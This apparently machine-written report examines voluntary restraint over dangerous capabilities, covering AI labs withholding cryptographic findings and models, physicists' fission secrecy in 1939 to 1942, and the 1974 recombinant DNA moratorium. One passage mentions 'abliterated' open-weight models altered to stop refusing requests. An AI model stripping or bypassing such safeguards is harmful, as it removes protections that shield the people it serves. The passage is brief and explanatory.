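# What happened to organizations that held back a dangerous capability on their own

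## What counts as holding back, and how its results can be judged

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

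Holding back means choosing not to build, publish, release or sell a capability that one has or could soon have. Physicists made this choice about nuclear fission from 1939, and biologists and software companies have made similar ones since. Many delays in the history of technology don't count, because the capability was out of reach or nobody chose to hold it back. For example, nobody built mechanized sawmills in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, according to Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog.

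The forms of holding back differ in how much the organization gives up. The most complete is not building the capability at all. An organization can also build it but not publish the results, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their methods. Or it can delay release. OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study. Staged release means publishing a system in steps, weaker versions first, while watching for harm. The steps can also widen the audience. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes developers who start with a small, selected group and expand it gradually, on the reasoning that a flaw does less damage while few people have the system. Under restricted access, only vetted users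 get the system.

Not building a capability is the only one of these forms that keeps the organization itself from using it. In the interview study, 20 participants gave a clear view on what AI companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected the companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant called internal-only use "a big risk factor" because outsiders would know less about it. So it matters who an organization withholds a capability from, as well as which capability it withholds.

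### Acting alone, under orders or by agreement

Restraint is unilateral when one organization or group adopts it without a law, contract or agreement that binds its rivals. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, drew a similar distinction among proposals for slowing AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). As a first step, he committed Anthropic on its own to giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. In a second step, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and in a third, governments would negotiate with one another. Amodei expected some of the agreements between companies to be legally difficult without government support. Rivals who jointly agree to keep a product off the market can violate competition law.

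Restraint counts as unilateral only when the organization chooses it, not when the law imposes it. Anthropic experienced both kinds within a few weeks. It had already chosen to limit access to Mythos because it feared cyberattacks (Associated Press, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, ABC News, 2026). Then, on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic objected to the order. It could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

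Compulsory secrecy dates back at least to the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets US agencies forbid inventors to disclose or even use their inventions, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes.

Agreements between rivals vary in how much they bind. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it created no legally binding rules. A company that kept such a promise while a competitor broke it would, in practice, be acting alone.

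A voluntary moratorium by a whole research community falls between a legal ban and one laboratory's decision to hold back. A moratorium is a declared stop to a kind of work, for a set time or until a condition is met. Biologists declared one on certain recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, though no law required it. If nearly everyone with the necessary skill takes part, nobody loses ground to a rival, and a scientist who defects risks losing the respect of colleagues.

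That kind of pressure can be strong and still give way quickly. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the research group AI Impacts describes a long-standing taboo on research into geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

Some cases are not clearly voluntary or compelled. Anthropic and OpenAI cited no legal order when they withheld their cryptographic methods, but they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. An organization may also hold back because it expects to be ordered to if it doesn't.

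### What it means to release a language model

Several of the more recent cases concern language models. A language model is a computer program that estimates what should come next in a stretch of text. It can write an answer, an essay or working software by doing this repeatedly. Its predictions depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called the model weights, rather than on rules written by hand. Training changes the weights little by little to improve the predictions. The first and largest stage of training, pretraining, uses a very large body of data. Later stages shape how the model responds to users, including which requests it refuses. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time.

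*Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that a model's weights hold what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a developer has to guard them. "Releasing" a model can therefore mean quite different things.

The developer can offer a public product, such as a chatbot on a website. It can also sell access through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to the model on the developer's computers and receive its reply. In both cases the developer keeps the weights, so it can watch how people use the model, block some uses, change the model overnight or cut off a customer. Researchers call this structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to Shevlane.

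The developer can also publish the weights for download, which makes the model "open-weight". People can then run it on their own machines, adapt it and study it without permission. The developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists both limits among the distinctive properties of downloadable weights. Users can also strip out the safeguards. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on language-model servers, describes "abliterated" models, whose weights someone has altered so that the models no longer refuse requests. A company that starts with an API can still publish the weights later, but it cannot take them back once it has done so.

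Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges these options on a scale with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. Full openness usually means publishing the training data and code along with the weights. Solaiman argues that every level involves tradeoffs, since tighter control reduces some risks but concentrates power with the developer. Staged release is a slightly odd fit for the scale because it is a way of moving through the other levels.

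A model can also be released at several levels at once. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) notes that Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, both through a website and as a free download. When a company says it has "released" or "withheld" a model, it helps to check which level it means.

### Five questions to ask of a case

The same questions apply whether the capability is a physics result, a microbe or a chatbot:

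1. What did the organization hold back?
2. What reasons did it give, and what other reasons did it probably have?
3. What did the restraint cost it in competition with others?
4. How soon did someone else have the same thing?
5. What did people do with the time?

The cryptography case is recent, so some of the answers are incomplete. The companies disclosed that the weaknesses exist but not how they found them. They did not explain why, but they wrote of giving defenders time to act, which was probably the reason. It is not known what they gave up by holding back, apart from the scientific credit that full publication would have brought. The time to imitation, meaning the period between the decision to hold back and the day someone else has an equivalent capability, may have been zero between the two companies, but outsiders cannot tell because the companies withheld the dates. The last question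 has the clearest answer so far, because both companies brought forward the move of their own systems to newer cryptography without these weaknesses, from several years out to the first half of 2027.

Competitive losses are the revenue, market position, staff, scientific credit or influence that an organization loses to rivals by holding back. Often the only evidence of these losses is the organization's own account. For example, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead", but gives no figure.

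It is also easy to confuse what an organization loses by holding back with what society loses. AI Impacts studied three technologies that societies had shunned or slowed, with hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars at stake. It could not say whether those in a position to act stood to gain closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. For instance, deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but it is not clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more.

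Measuring how long it takes others to imitate a withheld capability requires deciding what counts as the same capability. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, measures the delay separately for each group of users, up to the point when that group can first use an adequate substitute for a specified capability. A rival's model might match the original at finding software flaws but still be unable to break into a network unaided. The delay would then be over for flaw-finding but not for intrusion. Withholding can also delay defenders longer than attackers, for example if a spy agency can steal the weights or buy access through a middleman while the volunteers who maintain a piece of free software have to wait.

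Time gained has value only if someone uses it. Amodei thinks that proposals to pause AI in 2023 made little sense for this reason, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Commey gives a precise condition for the case in which a developer lets selected defenders have a model before everyone else. The defenders get an exclusive head start only if

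T_P < min(T_S, τ)

where T_P is the time they need to put protection in place, T_S is the time until attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the date of public release. Suppose the developer plans to release the model after 90 days and attackers have an equivalent after 60. Defenders who need 75 days have no head start at all, although the developer held the model back for three months.

### Why the answers are uncertain

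The value of restraint depends on what would have happened had the organization not held back, which nobody can observe. Using the time rivals take to imitate the capability as a substitute can overstate or understate that value. If a rival catches up in a year, early publication might have shortened that to three months, or it might have made no difference.

The length of a delay is also an unreliable measure of its benefit. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a company that postpones a pretraining run by six weeks but continues its other research delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. It also depends on the model's assumptions, and no later observation could confirm it directly, but the gap between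 six weeks and three days is still a reason not to infer the benefit of a delay from its length.

Motives are hard to judge because different fears can lead to the same decision. A company might shelve a chatbot after it accuses real people of invented crimes. Doing so would protect those people, spare the company a humiliating news story and avoid a libel suit. Outsiders can't tell which reason was decisive, and the managers may not have separated them either. Announcing a danger can also be good for business. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some of the warnings AI companies give about their own models might be scare marketing, often called "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", at a time when the companies need enormous sums from investors.

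An organization's response to a rival releasing something similar offers limited evidence of why it held back. A company that promptly follows may have cared only about its reputation, or it may have sincerely concluded that its restraint no longer prevented any harm.

Restraint is more likely to become widely known when a competitor overtakes the organization, because that makes a good story. An idea that a committee quietly drops leaves at most a few lines in the minutes. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) gives a sense of how strong this selection effect can be. In a public database of 2,109 AI-related incidents, it found 91 in which someone had abandoned an AI system. The system was already in use in 77 of them (85 percent), and only 5 percent ended at the proposal stage. Projects dropped that early seldom cause public incidents, so these figures don't show that organizations rarely drop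 AI projects early.

Maas argues that the same filter makes people underestimate how often restraint has happened. This bias is real, and it probably makes restraint look more futile than it is. Maas has also compiled a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need proper study. But a long list can overstate how common restraint is if it includes technologies that declined for other reasons. *Paths Untaken* attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to drivers who found petrol engines more masculine and better suited to touring. The limits of batteries at the time are at least as plausible an explanation, and if they were decisive, the case has little to do with restraint.

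## Physicists who kept nuclear fission results secret, 1939 to 1942

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into two lighter ones. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Berlin in December 1938 by bombarding uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles in the nucleus. *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (Meitner and Frisch, 1939) gave the physical explanation two months later. Splitting one uranium atom releases tens of millions of times as much energy as burning one carbon atom.

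A neutron has to start each split, so the process stops at once unless the breaking nucleus throws out neutrons of its own that split other nuclei. This is a chain reaction, and whether it can happen depends on a simple product:

k = ν × p

Here ν is the average number of neutrons each fission releases, and p is the chance that a released neutron causes another fission instead of escaping or being absorbed by something else. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows with every generation if k is above 1. At k = 2, about eighty generations are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

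If ν, the average number of neutrons released per fission, were 1 or less, nobody could build a nuclear bomb. If it were 2, at least half the neutrons would have to cause another fission, which is hard to arrange. The true value is about 2.5, which lowers the requirement to 40 percent. A bomb also needs the right material, either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, or the artificial element plutonium. But in early 1939 the open question was the value of ν.

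### Szilard's campaign of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. The historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard also proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and suspected he wanted money from the patent.

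Szilard was in the United States, without a job, when he heard about fission in January 1939. He wanted to reach Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University in New York from Fascist Italy, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, because they were the two people most likely to look for the neutrons.

Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" In his memoir, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls going with the physicist Isidor Rabi to ask why. Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent, and Rabi answered that 10 percent is not remote when people might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while he himself thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

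Szilard's first request to Joliot for secrecy was tentative. In his letter of February 2, he warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". But he said he was writing only as a precaution, to explain a cable he might send later. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and the Paris group assumed that Szilard had given up the idea.

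On March 3 Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with $2,000 borrowed from a friend. *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons* (Szilard and Zinn, 1939) explains that they had expected neutrons because the two fragments of a split uranium nucleus have a large excess of them. Fermi's group found them by a different method. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department history, reports that about two neutrons were released for each one absorbed.

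Both Columbia groups sent papers to the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the results back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority and have the journal delay the papers.

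Then Fermi and Szilard learned that Joliot's group had already reported in *Nature*, on March 18, that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases. He also thought continued silence would persuade Joliot to stop publishing, because the Americans would know Joliot's results without him knowing theirs.

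On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Hans Halban, one of Joliot's collaborators. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft agreed to help. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Denmark, doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he went along. A competing group in Washington also went along.

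Joliot refused to withhold his results. In his first cable he called the proposal very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had reported the Washington group's work in February. Szilard cabled back that this work was harmless. It concerned neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Joliot's final answer was "QUESTION STUDIED MY OPINION IS TO PUBLISH NOW". In a letter of April 19 he accepted the principle of an agreement but insisted that it include every laboratory likely to take up the question.

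The French physicists later gave other reasons, according to Weart. Joliot had little sympathy with secrecy, and they expected somebody to break the pact. They also needed to be first if they were to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. As far as they knew, the scheme came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia physics, and a cable from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them.

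George Pegram, who headed Columbia's physics department, then decided to release the American papers, partly because of a misunderstanding. Szilard had told the results to Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, under a pledge of secrecy. Rabi discovered that Goldhaber knew them and wrongly concluded that they had leaked.

### What followed within weeks

The second French paper appeared in *Nature* on April 22 and put the number of neutrons per fission between three and four. The estimate was too high, but it made a chain reaction look easy. At 3.5, only 29 percent of the neutrons would have to cause another fission to sustain the reaction.

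In Germany, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office on April 24, and Georg Joos wrote separately to the Reich Ministry of Education. By the end of the month the ministry was banning uranium exports and holding a secret meeting on military uses, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology. George Thomson warned the British government, and several physicists urged it to secure uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. Japan's government began studying fission weapons the same month.

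The Soviet dates are less certain. Weart suggests that the French results may have prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium around this time. *Issues in Science and Technology* reports that Kurchatov warned the government some weeks after August.

Weart seems generous in judging that Szilard's scheme came "within an inch of success". A pact might have kept the number private for a while, because few laboratories could do the experiment and only Paris and Columbia were then doing it. But every nuclear physicist in Berlin and Leningrad already knew from the March paper what to measure. The Americans also made little use of the months that followed. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

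### The second attempt, 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard started by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a long calculation concluding that uranium and graphite could probably sustain a chain reaction, and asked the editor, John Tate, not to print it. Tate (1940) agreed to hold the manuscript until Szilard released it.

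Szilard also used the paper as leverage by letting the White House know, through Albert Einstein, that he would publish it unless the government acted. The government's uranium committee met in April, but on secrecy, an admiral at the meeting suggested only that the physicists censor themselves.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, proposed a censorship committee within its research council. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history that the US government released in 1945, journal editors sent doubtful papers to Breit. He usually circulated them to the other five members of a subcommittee, then told the editors whether to publish. No law required anyone to take part. In AIP's interview *Gregory Breit* (1975), Breit recalled describing the subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning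 uranium. He also said that prejudice kept Szilard out of the group.

One important result was still published. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton had sent Szilard a manuscript predicting that ordinary uranium, after absorbing neutrons in a reactor, would turn into a new element that could undergo fission. This was plutonium, the easier route to a bomb, and Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication. But on June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, without seeing any connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Breit, and within a few weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject.

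The plan had changed little since Weisskopf's cable. Physicists still submitted their papers to establish priority, and journals still held them. But the German army was now overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The request also now came from a committee of the National Academy instead of a few refugees.

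The end of the race to publish probably mattered most. In 1939 each group had feared that another would publish first. By June 1940 the Europeans had stopped publishing, and a few American editors could hold back nearly all the remaining papers.

Breit's committee restricted only publication, whereas the biologists who joined the 1970s moratorium on recombinant DNA stopped the experiments themselves. Secrecy was no longer voluntary after June 1942, when the US government's bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, took charge of the research.

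### Graphite and the German choice of heavy water

The best-known claim that this secrecy was valuable concerns graphite. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones, so a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which contains a rare, heavier form of hydrogen, and graphite, a form of carbon, which was far easier to get.

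In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. When Szilard proposed keeping the result secret, Fermi "really lost his temper", but Pegram sided with Szilard and Fermi complied. Weart argues that publication might have changed the course of the war, because German physicists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, recounts that they depended on Norway for heavy water and that Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly interrupted the supply.

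The decisive German experiment in this story is one that Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made in Heidelberg in January 1941. They built a sphere of Siemens graphite 110 centimetres across, put a neutron source in the middle and measured how the number of slow neutrons changed with distance. From this they worked out the diffusion length L, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread before something absorbs them, and then the absorption:

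σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

N is the number of atoms in a given volume, and σₛ measures how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. The absorption, σₐ, came out at 9.2 millibarns, a unit for such probabilities. Bothe and Jensen burned some of the graphite and attributed 1.7 millibarns to impurities in the ash, leaving about 7.5 for carbon itself. Another German physicist, Karl-Heinz Höcker, had calculated that a reactor could not work if absorption was above 7.8 millibarns.

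After the war Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, blamed Bothe for the failure to use graphite and said air between the blocks had spoiled the measurement. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, tested the air explanation by simulating the experiment with modern data. Even 1 percent of air would have raised the absorption to 17.7 millibarns, far above what Bothe found. Bothe's main avoidable error was using too low a value for σₛ, the same value Fermi used. With that corrected, the absorption of the Siemens graphite was still 7.7 millibarns, mostly because it contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly.

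| Graphite | Absorption, corrected (millibarns) | Impurities, expressed as boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, tested by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGS/AGX, a standard American grade | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, made from a purer coke | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, made for Fermi's reactor in 1942 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |

German physicists knew about the boron problem. Joos called boron the most dangerous impurity in a report to the army in March 1940, ten months before Bothe's experiment. Bothe discounted boron because an earlier analysis of another sample had found none, but Wilhelm Hanle detected it in the Siemens graphite in April 1941. In its February 1942 review, the army acknowledged the contamination and concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

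*An Early History of Heavy Water* gives a slightly different account, in which the physicists had worked out further refining steps, but the army would not pay for trials and preferred Norwegian heavy water as the cheapest option. In either account, the physicists had the idea that impurities were to blame.

The Germans did lack clean coke, the raw material for graphite. Siemens had used American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, and the German steel industry was short of every kind of coke. The Americans solved the problem only in the winter of 1941–42, when they found an unusually pure coke from an oil company in Pennsylvania. Park and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the improvement in American graphite to this coke and the rest to better purification.

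Fermi's unpublished figure was 3.0 millibarns, the same value Heisenberg had estimated in 1939. If Bothe had seen it in print, he would have had good reason to suspect his graphite sooner, perhaps by a few months. A published American success might also have persuaded the German army to spend more. But it would not have supplied any coke, and the project had larger problems. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016) argues that the Nazi government gave up on building a bomb in 1942 because it would have taken many years and enormous industrial spending. The secrecy was sensible given what the Americans knew at the time, but it probably made little difference to the German choice of moderator.

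### What the silence gave away

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron, and announced it in the *Physical Review*. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no responses, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flerov concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

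Igor Golovin, who worked with Kurchatov, said the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets, according to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog. The remark is second-hand, but *Issues in Science and Technology* also reports that Kurchatov's group noticed the drop in fission papers and pressed Moscow harder. Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since 1941, so the government had other evidence besides Flerov's inference.

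The Americans did not hide their censorship of scientific journals. TIME reported this "voluntary censorship" and told its readers that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice because it could print so little new research. The censorship was much less effective at concealing that there was a project than at protecting technical details. Soviet physicists, for example, did not at first take carbon seriously as a moderator.

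### What it cost those who waited

Szilard expected secrecy to be hardest on young scientists, so he suggested that the government give extra pay to physicists who had not yet established a reputation, in return for not publishing. The government did not adopt the idea. Anderson held back his doctoral thesis on uranium when it was already in proof.

Most of the credit was only delayed. In 1946 Tate prepared 18 withheld letters and articles for publication. They included two papers on the discovery of plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues had submitted in January and March 1941, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951. But plutonium had become famous by then, and scientists with less spectacular papers may have lost more. The 1939 delay did Columbia little harm.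 Its papers came out on April 15, four weeks after the French announcement, but the French would have been first anyway.

Rabi warned Szilard in 1939 that his lone stand for secrecy would make his position at Columbia impossible, and Szilard's permission to work there as a guest ended that June. In the spring of 1940 the chairman of the uranium committee used the secrecy Szilard had asked for as a reason to propose leaving him and Fermi out of a meeting. They attended only after one of Szilard's allies objected.

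Szilard and Fermi kept working together despite their quarrels, and on December 2, 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining reactor, built with graphite. Szilard also stayed on good terms with Joliot. In July 1939 he wrote that physicists might still form "a sort of second line of defense", and the following April he tried again to interest Joliot in secrecy. In 1947 Joliot invited him to Paris to speak about modern physics and its social consequences.

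## Recombinant DNA: the moratorium of 1974 and the race to make insulin

In July 1974 eleven American scientists went further than the physicists of 1940 and asked colleagues around the world not to do certain experiments at all. The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different sources.

DNA carries information in a sequence of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of DNA, and most genes hold the instructions for a protein. Insulin, the hormone that many diabetics inject, is a protein. Nearly all living things use the same code to translate genes into proteins, so a bacterium can in principle make human insulin if it has the right gene.

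To move a gene, biologists cut DNA with an enzyme. One such enzyme, EcoRI, cuts wherever the sequence GAATTC occurs and leaves a short loose end, AATT, on each side of the cut. Any two of these ends fit together, even if one comes from a frog and the other from a bacterium, and another enzyme seals the join. The foreign gene usually goes into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. A plasmid or virus that carries a gene this way is called a vector. As the bacteria multiply, they make millions of copies of the gene, which is called cloning.

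Biologists preferred to use *E. coli*, the bacterium they knew best. But it also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

### The experiment Paul Berg put off

Janet Mertz, a graduate student, joined the Stanford laboratory of the biochemist Paul Berg in December 1970. She planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli* so that she could copy them and study what they did. She described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025). Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was alarmed that bacteria carrying a cancer gene might spread from person to person. He contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop.

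Berg saw no real danger at first and thought the work would help explain cancer. In October 1971 his colleague David Jackson joined SV40 to a bacterial plasmid in a test tube, making the first recombinant molecule from two unrelated species. That winter, after talking to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Berg suspended the work. Nobody in his laboratory put the molecule into a living cell. Mertz had already told him she wouldn't continue. Pollack's warning had made her uneasy, but she also had older doubts about genetic engineering, which she had first heard debated as a student at MIT.

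Both of them lost scientific credit because of the decision. In June 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis, a young professor in the department, showed that EcoRI made joining DNA very easy. Mertz used the method to make large amounts of the SV40 hybrid. When someone at a conference that August asked if she had put it into *E. coli*, she said she had sterilized it instead.

Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) read the Mertz and Davis paper and discussed it in Hawaii in November. By March 1973 they had joined two plasmids and grown the result in *E. coli*. By October they had cloned a frog gene with the help of John Morrow, another of Berg's students. Berg did not know about the frog experiment until it was finished, and Yi reports that Berg was quite upset.

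Rivals had a working method of gene cloning about fifteen months after Berg suspended his experiment, and had cloned an animal gene in less than two years. But they did not run the experiment he had suspended. Cohen and Boyer worked with genes for antibiotic resistance, and Morrow picked frog DNA partly because it was unlikely to worry anyone. Berg gave up being first with the general technique to avoid one dangerous use of it. He still shared the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Cohen and Boyer did not. Mertz, who might have become the first person to clone a gene, received no comparable reward.

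### The letter of July 1974

Boyer described the plasmid work at a conference in June 1973. Some of the younger scientists there were worried, and the conference's two chairs wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. The committee published its answer in *Science* on July 26, 1974.

In this letter, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

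- making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that such bacteria did not already have, or new combinations of resistance to useful antibiotics
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

The letter's signers wanted colleagues to think carefully before cloning any animal DNA, because it might contain hidden virus sequences. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They expected to postpone, and perhaps abandon, some worthwhile experiments.

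The pause seems to have held completely. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. Cook-Deegan's paper for a US bioethics commission, *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, also found no known violation of the voluntary phase.

Berg's committee succeeded where Szilard had failed in 1939, partly because it included some of the best-known people in the field and had the Academy's backing. Cohen and Boyer, who had the most to gain from continuing, signed the letter. The request also came in peacetime, left most gene splicing alone, and was due to be reconsidered at a meeting only months away.

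Some people suspected the Americans' motives anyway. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Swiss biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague describe the moratorium as a "closed shop". On this view, the Americans already had the first interesting results and would probably keep exploring them while everyone else waited.

There is no evidence that the Americans cheated, but Stanford was seeking commercial rights to the cloning method at the time. Cohen had disclosed the method to the university's licensing office on June 24, 1974, a month before the letter appeared, and Stanford applied for a patent in November. The filing deadline was close, so the timing may not have been deliberate. Cohen said he would not profit personally from the patent. Berg feared that publicity about it would derail the discussion of safety, according to Yi, and few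 biologists knew of the application before the international meeting in February.

### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

About 150 people met from February 24 to 27, 1975, at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Most were molecular biologists. Sixteen reporters also attended, on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended.

The participants had to decide whether the pause should continue. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind adequate barriers. The barriers should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and be stricter at first than later. They sorted experiments into four levels:

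| Level of risk | Main precautions | Typical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; access for staff only; safety cabinets for work that makes a spray | Cloning DNA from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves; filters on vacuum lines; air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Cloning DNA from mammals or animal viruses |
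| High | Airlocks; showers on leaving; treatment of all air and waste | Work that could produce a severely harmful organism |

The participants put more faith in biological containment than in these physical barriers. Biological containment means using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and vectors that cannot move into other hosts. The participants thought that such organisms could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", and they required weakened bacteria for the moderate and high levels. They kept a few experiments off limits altogether: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

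On the day the conference ended, the new NIH committee met and adopted the draft statement as interim rules. So the voluntary pause lasted seven months for most of the experiments it covered. The two-year moratorium described in some histories runs to June 1976, when the NIH issued its full guidelines. Many laboratories probably did wait that long, because they first needed suitable rooms and weakened bacteria.

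The guidelines also set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and required the NIH director to certify each new vector before anyone used it. They applied to federally funded research, although Cook-Deegan writes that privately funded researchers generally followed them voluntarily.

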